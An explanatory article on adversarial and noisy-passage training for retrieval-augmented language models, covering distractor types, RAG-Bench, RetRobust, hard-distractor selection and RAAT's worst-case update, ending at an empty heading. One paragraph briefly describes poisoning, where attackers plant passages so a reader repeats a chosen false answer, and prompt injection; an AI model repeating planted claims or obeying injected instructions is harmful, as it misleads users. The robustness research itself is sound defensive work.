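# Adversarial training for language models that must read noisy context

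## What are noisy passages, and how do they lead a model astray?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to read before it answers a question. A search component, the retriever, uses the question to fetch a handful of passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. The system puts these passages in front of the question, and the language model, called the reader here, writes an answer from the whole text. This helps because a model's own memory is incomplete on rare facts and stops at the date its training ended, whereas a document collection can be updated overnight.

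A passage that contains the correct answer is called a gold passage. Retrievers rank text by how well it matches the question, but a good match may not contain the answer. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, using the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", an American soap opera. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, correctly answers Steve Burton from memory. It gets the answer wrong when the question follows a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage contains nothing false, but it is a distracting passage, or distractor, because it does not help answer the question and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

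### Training and scoring a reader

Yoran and colleagues find this brittleness unsurprising, since language models do not normally see retrieved passages during training. The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Here each example consists of a question, some passages and the correct answer. The model reads and writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token of the correct answer it assigns a probability, given everything that comes before. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

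$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $x'$ is the question together with its passages, $y$ is the correct answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The loss is standard, but the notation comes from *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the training method RAAT.

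As a made-up example, suppose "Steve Burton" is two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is then about 0.46. If the Gerhardt passage lowers the first probability to 0.1, the loss rises to about 1.26. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The loss also measures how much a given passage worsens the reader's predictions, and worst-case training relies on this measurement.

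Researchers usually score a model's answers in two ways. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Steve Burton", the answer "Actor Steve Burton" scores zero on EM but 0.8 on F1, with a precision of two thirds and a recall of one. Extra words lower a correct answer's score on both measures, which matters when the model has not been trained in the expected answer format.

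### Three kinds of noise

Earlier work mostly split passages into relevant and irrelevant ones. Fang and colleagues thought this too coarse and separated three kinds of noise. For the General Hospital question they would look like this:

- Unrelated noise is off the topic, for example a passage on the melting point of tin.
- Related noise is on the topic but lacks the answer. The Jason Gerhardt passage is of this kind.
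- Counterfactual noise is on the topic and states a false answer, for example a cast list for the soap with another actor's name where Steve Burton's should be.

The labels vary between papers. Fang and colleagues call the first two types "irrelevant retrieval noise" and "relevant retrieval noise", while Yoran and colleagues call both "irrelevant". The types also lack sharp boundaries, and later work scores each passage by how strongly it distracts a particular reader model.

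All three kinds can arise by accident. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) lists typical causes of errors in a document store: data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions, misread scans, and outdated pages that nobody removed. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants passages so that the retriever fetches them and the reader repeats a false answer the attacker chose. A prompt injection differs from both accidental errors and poisoning because the passage contains an instruction to the model instead of a claim about the world. Training against noisy passages mostly targets accidental noise, though some methods use an attacker to write harder training passages.

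### Two early experiments

The problem is older than RAG. In 2017 the leading test of machine reading was SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions, each about one Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it to the end of the paragraph. A program replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, supplied a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about the jersey number of a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong system of the day changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

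Inserting an adversarial sentence into each passage cut the average F1 of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were words taken from the inserted sentence. Their attack tried up to five candidate sentences per question and kept the one that did the most damage. Human F1 fell 13.1 points under this attack, but only 3.4 when the attack used a random candidate, so most of the human loss came from ordinary mistakes.

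They also retrained one system on paragraphs with such sentences added, which raised its F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the list of fake answers and moved the inserted sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning, the retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject a few names it had seen as fake answers in training.

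Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested large language models on school arithmetic. In a typical problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model must find Jessica's current age. They added a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24. They ran OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains an example solved step by step. The model solved 95.0% of 100 base problems, but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. For only 6% of the base problems, it answered correctly with every variant of the added sentence. The 95.0% is a little inflated because the base set included only problems that at least one prompting technique could solve, but the added sentence still caused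 the drop.

Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence stayed on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it did not. Sentences that mentioned a character from the problem lowered accuracy more than those with new names. Telling the model in the prompt that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. A majority vote over twenty sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that newer models were still significantly sensitive to controlled distractors in a synthetic arithmetic test.

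### RAG-Bench

Fang and colleagues applied this kind of test to retrieved passages in a benchmark called RAG-Bench. They took questions from three public sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. For each question, they retrieved ten Wikipedia passages with DPR, which turns questions and passages into vectors and finds the passages closest to the question. They kept only questions with at least two gold passages among the ten.

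The noise came from the same pool. Related noise was the passage most pertinent to the question among those without the answer. Unrelated noise was a random passage fetched for some other question. Counterfactual noise was one of the two gold passages with the answer replaced by a wrong name or entity, which is presumably why the filter requires two. The training set has 4,500 questions and the test set 3,000, both drawn equally from the three sources.

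Before training anything, they tested six existing models with the gold passage alone and with one noisy passage added to it. The F1 scores were:

| Reader, without further training | Gold only | + unrelated | + related | + counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 |
| Qwen-7B | 62.57 | 61.48 | 55.50 | 53.26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.27 | 63.25 | 62.27 | 62.07 |
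| Qwen-14B | 67.45 | 66.71 | 61.88 | 58.65 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.43 | 70.05 | 65.97 | 63.91 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.98 | 72.24 | 70.65 | 69.00 |

Every kind of noise lowered every model's score, and counterfactual passages always lowered it the most. Fang and colleagues conclude that larger models of the same family are more robust. The Llama results clearly support this for unrelated noise, with a loss of 9.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 at 70 billion. The support is weaker for counterfactual noise, where the loss fell from 13.8 points at 7B to 7.2 at 13B but was 7.5 at 70B. Size also doesn't fully explain robustness to unrelated noise, since Qwen-7B lost only 1.1 points, compared with 9.4 for Llama-2-7B. The models and figures in the table are long out of date, but tests in *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) still found large average drops, ranging from about 9% to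 80%.

### When the gold passage is missing, late or outnumbered

RAG-Bench is an easy test in one respect, because the gold passage is always present, with only one noisy passage beside it. The filter also removed questions that a working system would have to handle, about half of the Natural Questions test set and 38% of TriviaQA's, on which DPR had done less well.

How much the gold passage protects the reader depends on the noise. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote two misleading contexts for each of 959 multiple-choice questions, both pointing to the same wrong option. One is a form of related noise, true but about a different year, place or entity. The other is plainly false. They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model answered correctly with no context. The models chose the wrong option in 29.3% of cases when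 given only the true but misplaced context, and in 75.4% when given only the false one. Adding a gold context lowered these figures to 0.9% and 21.0%. The false context misled the models far more often when it came before the gold context (38.1%) than when it came after (3.9%).

The 0.9% seems at odds with RAG-Bench, where related noise hurt Llama-2-7B almost as much as counterfactual noise did, even with the gold passage present. But the tests differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues used newer models, multiple-choice questions, and contexts that made a single claim and stated its year or place. They say such explicit cues may understate the problem. A near-miss is harder to spot in a full Wikipedia passage. Even spotting it may not be enough, because in a separate check, models that had correctly judged that a context did not apply to the question still picked the wrong option it supported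 20.3% of the time.

When retrieval returns no gold passage, the reader can do worse than with no retrieval. In the *RAGStress* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% on exam questions from memory, 98.6% with clean documents and 27% with documents containing factual errors. The clean score is high largely because the documents are rewritten exam items with the answer included, so the drop from 42.3% to 27% is more informative. Documents without any false claim can lower scores similarly. The model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a 30–40% relative drop in factual scores when the model received documents that lacked the answer, compared with no documents. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, found that readers often fail to notice when a set of documents lacks the answer or contradicts itself, and then frequently make something up.

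The share of hard distractors also matters, but accuracy does not fall in proportion to it. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions as hard distractors replace easy ones. In a context of 4,000 tokens, accuracy falls from 89.0% with no hard distractors to 84.0% when they make up 80% of the filler. At 128,000 tokens, the same change lowers accuracy from 87.0% to 62.5%, and it is already down to 72.5% when hard distractors make up a tenth of the filler.

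### Why unrelated text does any harm

A false passage gives the model a wrong answer to copy, but even a passage on an unrelated topic, which offers no rival answer, lowered Llama-2-7B's score by nine points. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions it had answered correctly from memory. EM fell by 64.0 points with noisy passages and by 57.0 with gold-standard retrieval, and the difference was not statistically significant. Scores on questions chosen this way can only go down, which inflates the size of both drops. Still, the mere presence of extra text seems to disturb a small model.

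Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five open models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. In their running example, they put one sentence before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the model's score for "Berlin", before the model converts scores into probabilities. "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised the score by 4.8, and a sentence naming Munich as the capital lowered it by 2.6. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false sentence about Munich. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, probably because it works as a solved example of the same task, which makes it more helpful than the Gerhardt passage, another related text.

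Part of the harm comes from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. When an unrelated sentence is present, these heads attend partly to it and carry less information from the question, which accounts for most of their lost support for "Berlin". The sentence about computers does little to lower that support directly. These heads are largely separate from the ones that pull answers out of a gold passage, which suggests that a model could learn to ignore noise without reading any worse. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten such heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. Without any training, the models regained 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks, though they became slightly worse at using helpful context.

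## How far does plain training on noisy passages go?

Noisy training is the simplest way to make a reader more robust. It is ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of useful and noisy passages that researchers choose in advance, and it does not adjust to how well the reader performs. Adversarial methods need more compute and are harder to run, so they have to beat this baseline to be worth using.

### RetRobust

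Yoran and colleagues ask two things of a robust reader: a relevant passage should improve its answers, and an irrelevant one should not make them worse. Their method, RetRobust, fine-tunes Llama-2-13B on examples of both situations. Single-hop questions, which need only one fact, come from Natural Questions. Each question gets one of three passages, with equal probability:

- the top Google result from Wikipedia,
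- the lowest-ranked result that the search returned, at rank 9.3 on average,
- a random passage, meaning the top result for some other question.

The low-ranked passage is often related noise and the random one is unrelated noise. The recipe includes no deliberately counterfactual passages.

Yoran and colleagues needed only a thousand questions to train a 13-billion-parameter model to handle noisy passages. Before training, they dropped the questions that code-davinci-002, a model with 175 billion parameters, could not answer from memory, because training a model to give answers it neither knows nor finds in the passage teaches it to make things up. The filter is only approximate, since the smaller model will not know everything the larger one does.

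Training data for multi-hop questions takes more work to build. To answer "Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?", the reader must find out who the father was and then where he died. It writes these intermediate questions and answers itself, and the retriever runs again after each intermediate question. Training therefore needs a correct series of intermediate questions and answers, called a decomposition, which most datasets lack. Yoran and colleagues had code-davinci-002 write decompositions without retrieval and then filtered them. 2WikiMQA supplies intermediate answers, so they discarded any decomposition that did not contain them. StrategyQA has yes/no questions and supplies only the final answer, which bad reasoning can reach by luck, so they sampled five decompositions per question and kept one only if all five ended in the correct answer. In a manual check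 of 50 decompositions per dataset, about 90% were correct for StrategyQA and over 95% for 2WikiMQA.

Each step then became a training example, again with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage. About 500 questions per dataset produced about 1,500 examples, and each training run took at most 3.5 hours on one GPU.

For comparison, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned one reader without passages and another with top-ranked passages only. The scores below are F1 for 2WikiMQA and EM for the other two:

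| Test set | Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top-ranked only | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 34.1 | – | – |
| | top-ranked | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| | low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | none | 42.2 | – | – |
| | top-ranked | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| | random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
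| StrategyQA | none | 69.8 | – | – |
| | top-ranked | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| | low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| | random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

When given a random passage, RetRobust scores almost the same as the reader trained and tested without passages, so unrelated text barely hurts its performance. It beats that reader by an average of 2.7 points when given top-ranked passages.

The deliberate noise explains only part of the improvement, though. Compared with training on top-ranked passages alone, RetRobust gains 3.2 points on average when the test passage is random, but only 0.4 when it is low-ranked and 0.2 when it is top-ranked. This is probably because top search results already include many near-misses, so a reader trained on them is exposed to some related noise.

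Yoran and colleagues also report that their 13-billion-parameter reader scored 45.7 on Natural Questions with top-ranked passages, while the best prompted version of Llama-2-70B scored 42.4. They conclude that size alone does not make a model good at using retrieval. But the 13-billion-parameter reader scored 42.8 when trained without any passages, so a good part of the advantage comes simply from fine-tuning on the task.

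Filtering is an alternative to training. Yoran and colleagues used a small entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, to check each answer against the passage. If the passage did not support the answer, the system answered from memory. With random passages, this kept Llama-2-13B, without further training, at the score it got from memory on all the test sets. But the filter also rejected useful passages, and on 2WikiMQA it lowered the score with top-ranked passages from 56.0 to 39.9.

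### Scoring how distracting a passage is

RetRobust picks its noise by search rank, which is a weak indicator of how badly a passage will mislead the reader. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the number and length of passages fixed and replaced hard distractors with weaker ones. This recovered 6.0 EM points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small open models, so the harm does not come from the amount of text alone. Better search does not solve the problem. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, placed one gold passage among growing numbers of distractors and found that distractors from a stronger retriever did more damage than those from a weaker one.

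Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a score. They give a model a question $q$ and a single passage $p$ that lacks the answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P_\theta(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

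A score near 0 means the model declines to answer from an unhelpful passage, and a score near 1 means it answers anyway. The calculation needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model need not generate text. To make sure that abstaining is correct, Amiraz and colleagues first remove every passage that contains the answer or that an entailment model classifies as supporting it.

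One of their questions asks when the anime One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005. A passage about a later English dub, which began there on September 29, 2007, scored 1.0 on all seven models they tested. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in its context.

The score wrongly counts a model as distracted when it ignores the instruction to abstain and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this affects all passages for a question about equally, so the score can still rank them. But that argument doesn't justify their fixed cut-offs, above 0.8 for hard passages and below 0.2 for weak ones. Falcon-3-3B, for example, often failed to abstain regardless of the passage, so most passages got high distraction scores.

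Even so, the score predicts harm when a gold passage is present. Adding a hard distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, while adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. Different models also ranked passages similarly, so a passage that distracts one model will probably distract another.

### Finding and writing hard distractors

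Amiraz and colleagues looked for distracting passages in three ways. The simplest was to take the highest-ranked search result that lacks the answer, either from the original ranking or after a second model, called a reranker, had re-sorted the top 20 results. With reranking, the wrong passages near the top were more distracting, presumably because a passage that two models mistakenly rank highly is also likely to mislead the language model that reads it.

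They also altered the search itself. Their "answer-skewed" retriever compares vectors, as DPR does, but first subtracts the vector of the correct answer $a$ from that of the question:

$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_D$ produce the question and passage vectors. The subtraction makes the search favor text that concerns the question but not its answer. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ worked best. At 0.5 the search returned nearly the same passages as before, and at 2 it returned passages that were off topic.

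The remaining passages were fabrications, meaning misleading passages written by a language model, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote four types:

- Related topic: a passage on a neighbouring subject, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asks for Lincoln's own.
- Hypothetical: a situation, imagined or in the past, in which the answer would be different.
- Negation: a wrong answer that the passage itself labels as wrong.
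- Modal statement: a wrong answer presented as a guess.

Modal statements distracted the models most on average, and related-topic passages least. Search with reranking produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but another method produced a more distracting one for about 48% of questions. Combining the methods therefore gives harder training material than search alone.

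### Does harder noise make better training?

Amiraz and colleagues tested this by building three training sets from the same 800 questions in Natural Questions, with five passages per question. "Retrieve" uses the top five search results, and "Rerank" uses the top five after reranking. In "Hard", half of the examples contain one gold passage and the four most distracting passages found by any method, and the other half contain the five most distracting passages and no gold one. They shuffled the passages and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set.

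The test questions came from the rest of Natural Questions and from three datasets not used in training (PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQ). Each test set had equal shares of contexts built in each of the three ways. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than EM.

| Test set | Training set | 3B, all | 8B, all | 3B, no gold | 8B, no gold | 3B, with gold | 8B, with gold |
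|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 51.4 | 56.7 |
| | Retrieve | 40.7 | 46.9 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 57.1 | 62.4 |
| | Rerank | 39.7 | 47.0 | 11.5 | 19.9 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| | Hard | 42.8 | 49.4 | 21.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | none | 35.9 | 39.3 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 55.7 | 61.3 |
| | Retrieve | 40.1 | 49.5 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 62.6 | 73.2 |
| | Rerank | 39.1 | 51.2 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 60.3 | 75.1 |
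| | Hard | 43.2 | 50.4 | 14.9 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | none | 67.8 | 73.5 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 | 86.4 |
| | Retrieve | 67.6 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 56.8 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| | Rerank | 64.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 58.4 | 76.7 | 87.5 |
| | Hard | 74.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 68.9 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| WebQ | none | 41.9 | 40.6 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| | Retrieve | 42.1 | 48.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
| | Rerank | 41.3 | 48.6 | 20.3 | 30.4 | 54.1 | 59.6 |
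| | Hard | 49.7 | 51.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 59.7 |

Hard training gave the best overall accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the 8B model on PopQA, where the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from questions without a gold passage, where Hard training beat the best alternative by 5.3 to 16.1 points for the 3B model and by 3.6 to 11.0 for the 8B model. When a gold passage was present, the 8B model scored lower on every test set after Hard training than after the best ordinary training, by up to 3.9 points.

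These results call for caution because a third of each test set was built in the same way as the Hard training set. On the other two thirds, which are ordinary search results, the 8B model with Hard training scored 0.3 to 5.1 points below the best alternative on all four test sets. Its higher overall scores therefore come entirely from the third that resembles its training, and anyone running an 8B reader on ordinary search results would have done better with ordinary training passages. The 3B model also did worse on ordinary results for Natural Questions and PopQA, but it did better on TriviaQA and WebQ.

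Second, the Hard set also differs from the others in how often the gold passage is missing. Half of its examples have no gold passage, whereas the published averages imply that ordinary search misses it for only about a fifth of the Natural Questions test set. A reader that sees many such examples gets more practice at answering from memory, which is where the gains appear. The experiment did not include a fourth training set with easy distractors and the gold passage missing half the time, which would have separated the effect of harder distractors from that of missing gold passages.

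### What the mixture teaches

The share of examples with a gold passage matters because fine-tuning reinforces whatever lowers the loss, including shortcuts. If every example has a gold passage, the reader can learn to assume that the answer is always in the text, and it isn't trained on cases where retrieval fails. If no example has one, the passages don't help lower the loss, so the reader will probably learn to ignore them and answer from memory, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

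*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of training examples that include the gold passage. The best share was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. The method trains a reader for one particular document collection, normally with four distractors beside the gold passage. Leaving the gold passage out of some examples is meant to force the model to memorise the collection. That will help less with a general-purpose reader, which must handle documents it has never seen.

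The clearest evidence comes from Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*. They trained a small reader of an older design on contexts of ten passages, of which one, two or three were gold, and then tested it on each kind of context. The scores are EM on Natural Questions:

| Gold passages per ten in training | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 |
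|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 |

On each test, the reader trained on the same proportion of gold passages scores highest. When there is only one gold passage, the reader trained with three scores almost 16 points lower than the reader trained with one. Apparently, a reader that rarely has to search for the answer learns to be less selective. When three of the ten passages were gold, the reader trained with three gave them 47% of its attention in one of the later layers, compared with 56% for the reader trained with one. Akimoto and colleagues stress that even the reader trained on a mixture of proportions fits its own mixture best. Still, it never scores more than 2.3 points below the reader trained on the test's own proportion, so a broad mixture is a safe choice when the quality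 of future search results is unknown.

Position can become a shortcut too. If the gold passage always comes first, the reader can lower its loss by reading only the first passage, much as Jia and Liang's retrained system learned to skip the last sentence. Language models already attend more to the beginning and end of a long input, as Jin and colleagues note, so a fixed position could make this bias worse. Shuffling the passages, as Amiraz and colleagues do, removes the shortcut, but a reader trained on shuffled passages cannot learn to use the information in a good retriever's ranking.

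Newer systems still commonly train on noisy passages. *Zero-RAG* (2025) uses a mix of training examples, some with relevant passages, some with distractors and some with no passages. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the second half of each list of search results with partly relevant and irrelevant passages, and can also shuffle the order. In *RAGShaper* (2026), a search agent that issues its own queries over several steps averaged 48.8 EM when trained with distractors and 33.8 when trained only on clean examples.

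### What a fixed mixture cannot do

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning faces a trade-off however good the mixture is. A model decides how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$ from a score $x_i^T W x_j$, where the $x$ are vectors that represent the tokens and $W$ holds learned weights. Fine-tuning adds a term $x_i^T \Delta W x_j$. To filter out noise, this term must be strongly negative for noisy tokens. It must also be nearly equal for all useful tokens, or it will disturb how the model divides its attention among them. To keep that attention within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the ideal, the added term may vary across useful tokens by at most about

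$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For a tolerance of 10%, that is about 0.1. Liu and colleagues propose passing the added term through a function that is steep near zero and flattens farther out. This separates noisy tokens from useful ones while keeping the useful ones close together.

The 8B model's small losses on questions with a gold passage are consistent with this argument, though the larger share of examples without a gold passage could also explain them. The argument is weaker if different attention heads can do the two jobs. Liu and colleagues agree that this division would be ideal, but doubt that fine-tuning changes a model enough to produce it. Kukreja and colleagues found that the heads disturbed by noise are largely separate from those that read the gold passage, which suggests that some of this division already exists.

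A more basic limit of a fixed mixture is that it stays the same while the reader changes. In an invented example, the average loss starts at 1.2 on unrelated noise and 1.3 on related noise, then falls to 0.2 and 1.0 after a few hundred updates. The reader has nearly mastered unrelated noise, but RetRobust would still give a third of its examples a random passage. Hard distractors chosen in advance can also become outdated, because their scores come from a model before its training. The agreement between models on which passages distract suggests that the rankings may change slowly, but Amiraz and colleagues did not rescore the passages during training. RAAT, which Fang and colleagues compared with RetRobust on RAG-Bench, instead measures the reader's current loss on each kind of noise and trains on the worst.

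## How does training on the worst of several contexts work?

Worst-case training comes from image classification. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick way to choose harmful changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

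$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained such a network on ordinary and attacked images with equal weight, recomputing the attack as the network changed. The error on attacked images fell to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the type of noise. The effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, so such changes rarely produce a hard case.

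Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula, the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most for the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower that worst loss. In practice, training alternates between running the attack to find a change that raises the loss and taking an ordinary gradient step on the changed image.

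If the largest loss over $S$ is small, no change in $S$ can fool the network. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$, and it holds only if the attack finds the worst change inside it. Mądry and colleagues could not try every change, but attacks from many random starting points ended at similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks were still over 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

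### From pixels to passages

Words can't be changed imperceptibly the way pixels can, so an attack on text usually chooses from a list of alternatives. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) let the attacker replace words with synonyms. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so their attack searched for one that the model handled badly, running the model up to 1,000 times per example. The replacements must also leave the correct answer unchanged, which is hard to ensure. An earlier attack had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review, which reversed its meaning.

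Ivgi and Berant compared two ways of training on such attacks. In offline augmentation, researchers attack a finished model once and train a new model on the results. In online augmentation, they attack the current model at every training step, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Online augmentation made models considerably more robust on three tasks but required much more computation. Offline augmentation did no better than adding four to eight random synonym variants of each example, which took about a tenth of the training time. Random variation was therefore a strong baseline for text, unlike for images, and a worst-case method has to beat it.

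Adding noisy passages to a reader's context makes the attack much simpler. The attacker chooses which passage to add. When there are only a few candidates, training can run the reader on each and keep the one with the highest loss, which gives the exact inner maximum without a search. The correct answer stays the same because the gold passage remains in the context.

### RAAT's update

RAAT, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses four contexts per question: the gold passage alone, and the gold passage with one unrelated, related or counterfactual passage. Writing $C(x)$ for the four contexts of question $x$, the min-max objective becomes

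$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in C(x)}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

For each question, training takes these steps:

1. Run the reader on all four contexts and compute the loss of the correct answer in each.
2. Find the largest loss, $\ell_{\max}$, and the smallest, $\ell_{\min}$.
3. Add a penalty for the gap between them to the largest loss, and update the parameters to lower the total.

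The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \ell_{\max} + w\,(\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min})^2, \qquad w = 0.1$$

Fang and colleagues added the gap penalty to keep the reader from specialising in one type of noise. The full method multiplies this loss by 2 and adds a classification loss that teaches the reader to label the type of noise. They trained Llama-2-7B for two passes over 4,500 questions, updating it once per question in each pass, for a total of 9,000 updates.

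The passages stay the same throughout training, and Fang and colleagues included a file of the ones they used in their code repository. Only the choice among contexts adapts to the reader, so RAAT lies somewhere between offline and online augmentation. Updating on only the worst context saves less computation than it might seem to, because the reader must still process all four contexts to find the worst, and the classification loss trains on all four.

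RAAT picks the worst context separately for each question. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), another form of worst-case training, averages the loss within each group of examples and trains on the group with the highest average. If the groups are noise types, the two methods can behave very differently. Suppose one question has a loss of 0.2 with related noise and 1.0 with counterfactual noise, and a second question has the reverse. Both noise types average 0.6, so group DRO has no worse group to prioritise. RAAT trains the first question on counterfactual noise and the second on related noise, where each has a loss of 1.0. RAAT also gives every question one update per pass, so a question with a wrong reference answer cannot dominate training by always having the highest loss.

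Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO failed when a large network fitted its training data perfectly. Even the worst group's training loss was then close to zero, but the network still did badly on new examples from some groups. Penalising large parameters more strongly, or stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points. RAAT could fail in the same way, since a model with 7 billion parameters can memorise 4,500 short answers. Once all four losses are near zero, neither the choice of context nor the gap penalty has much effect. Training for only two passes at a low learning rate may have prevented this, but Fang and colleagues do not report how far the losses fell.

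### Average, worst case and variance

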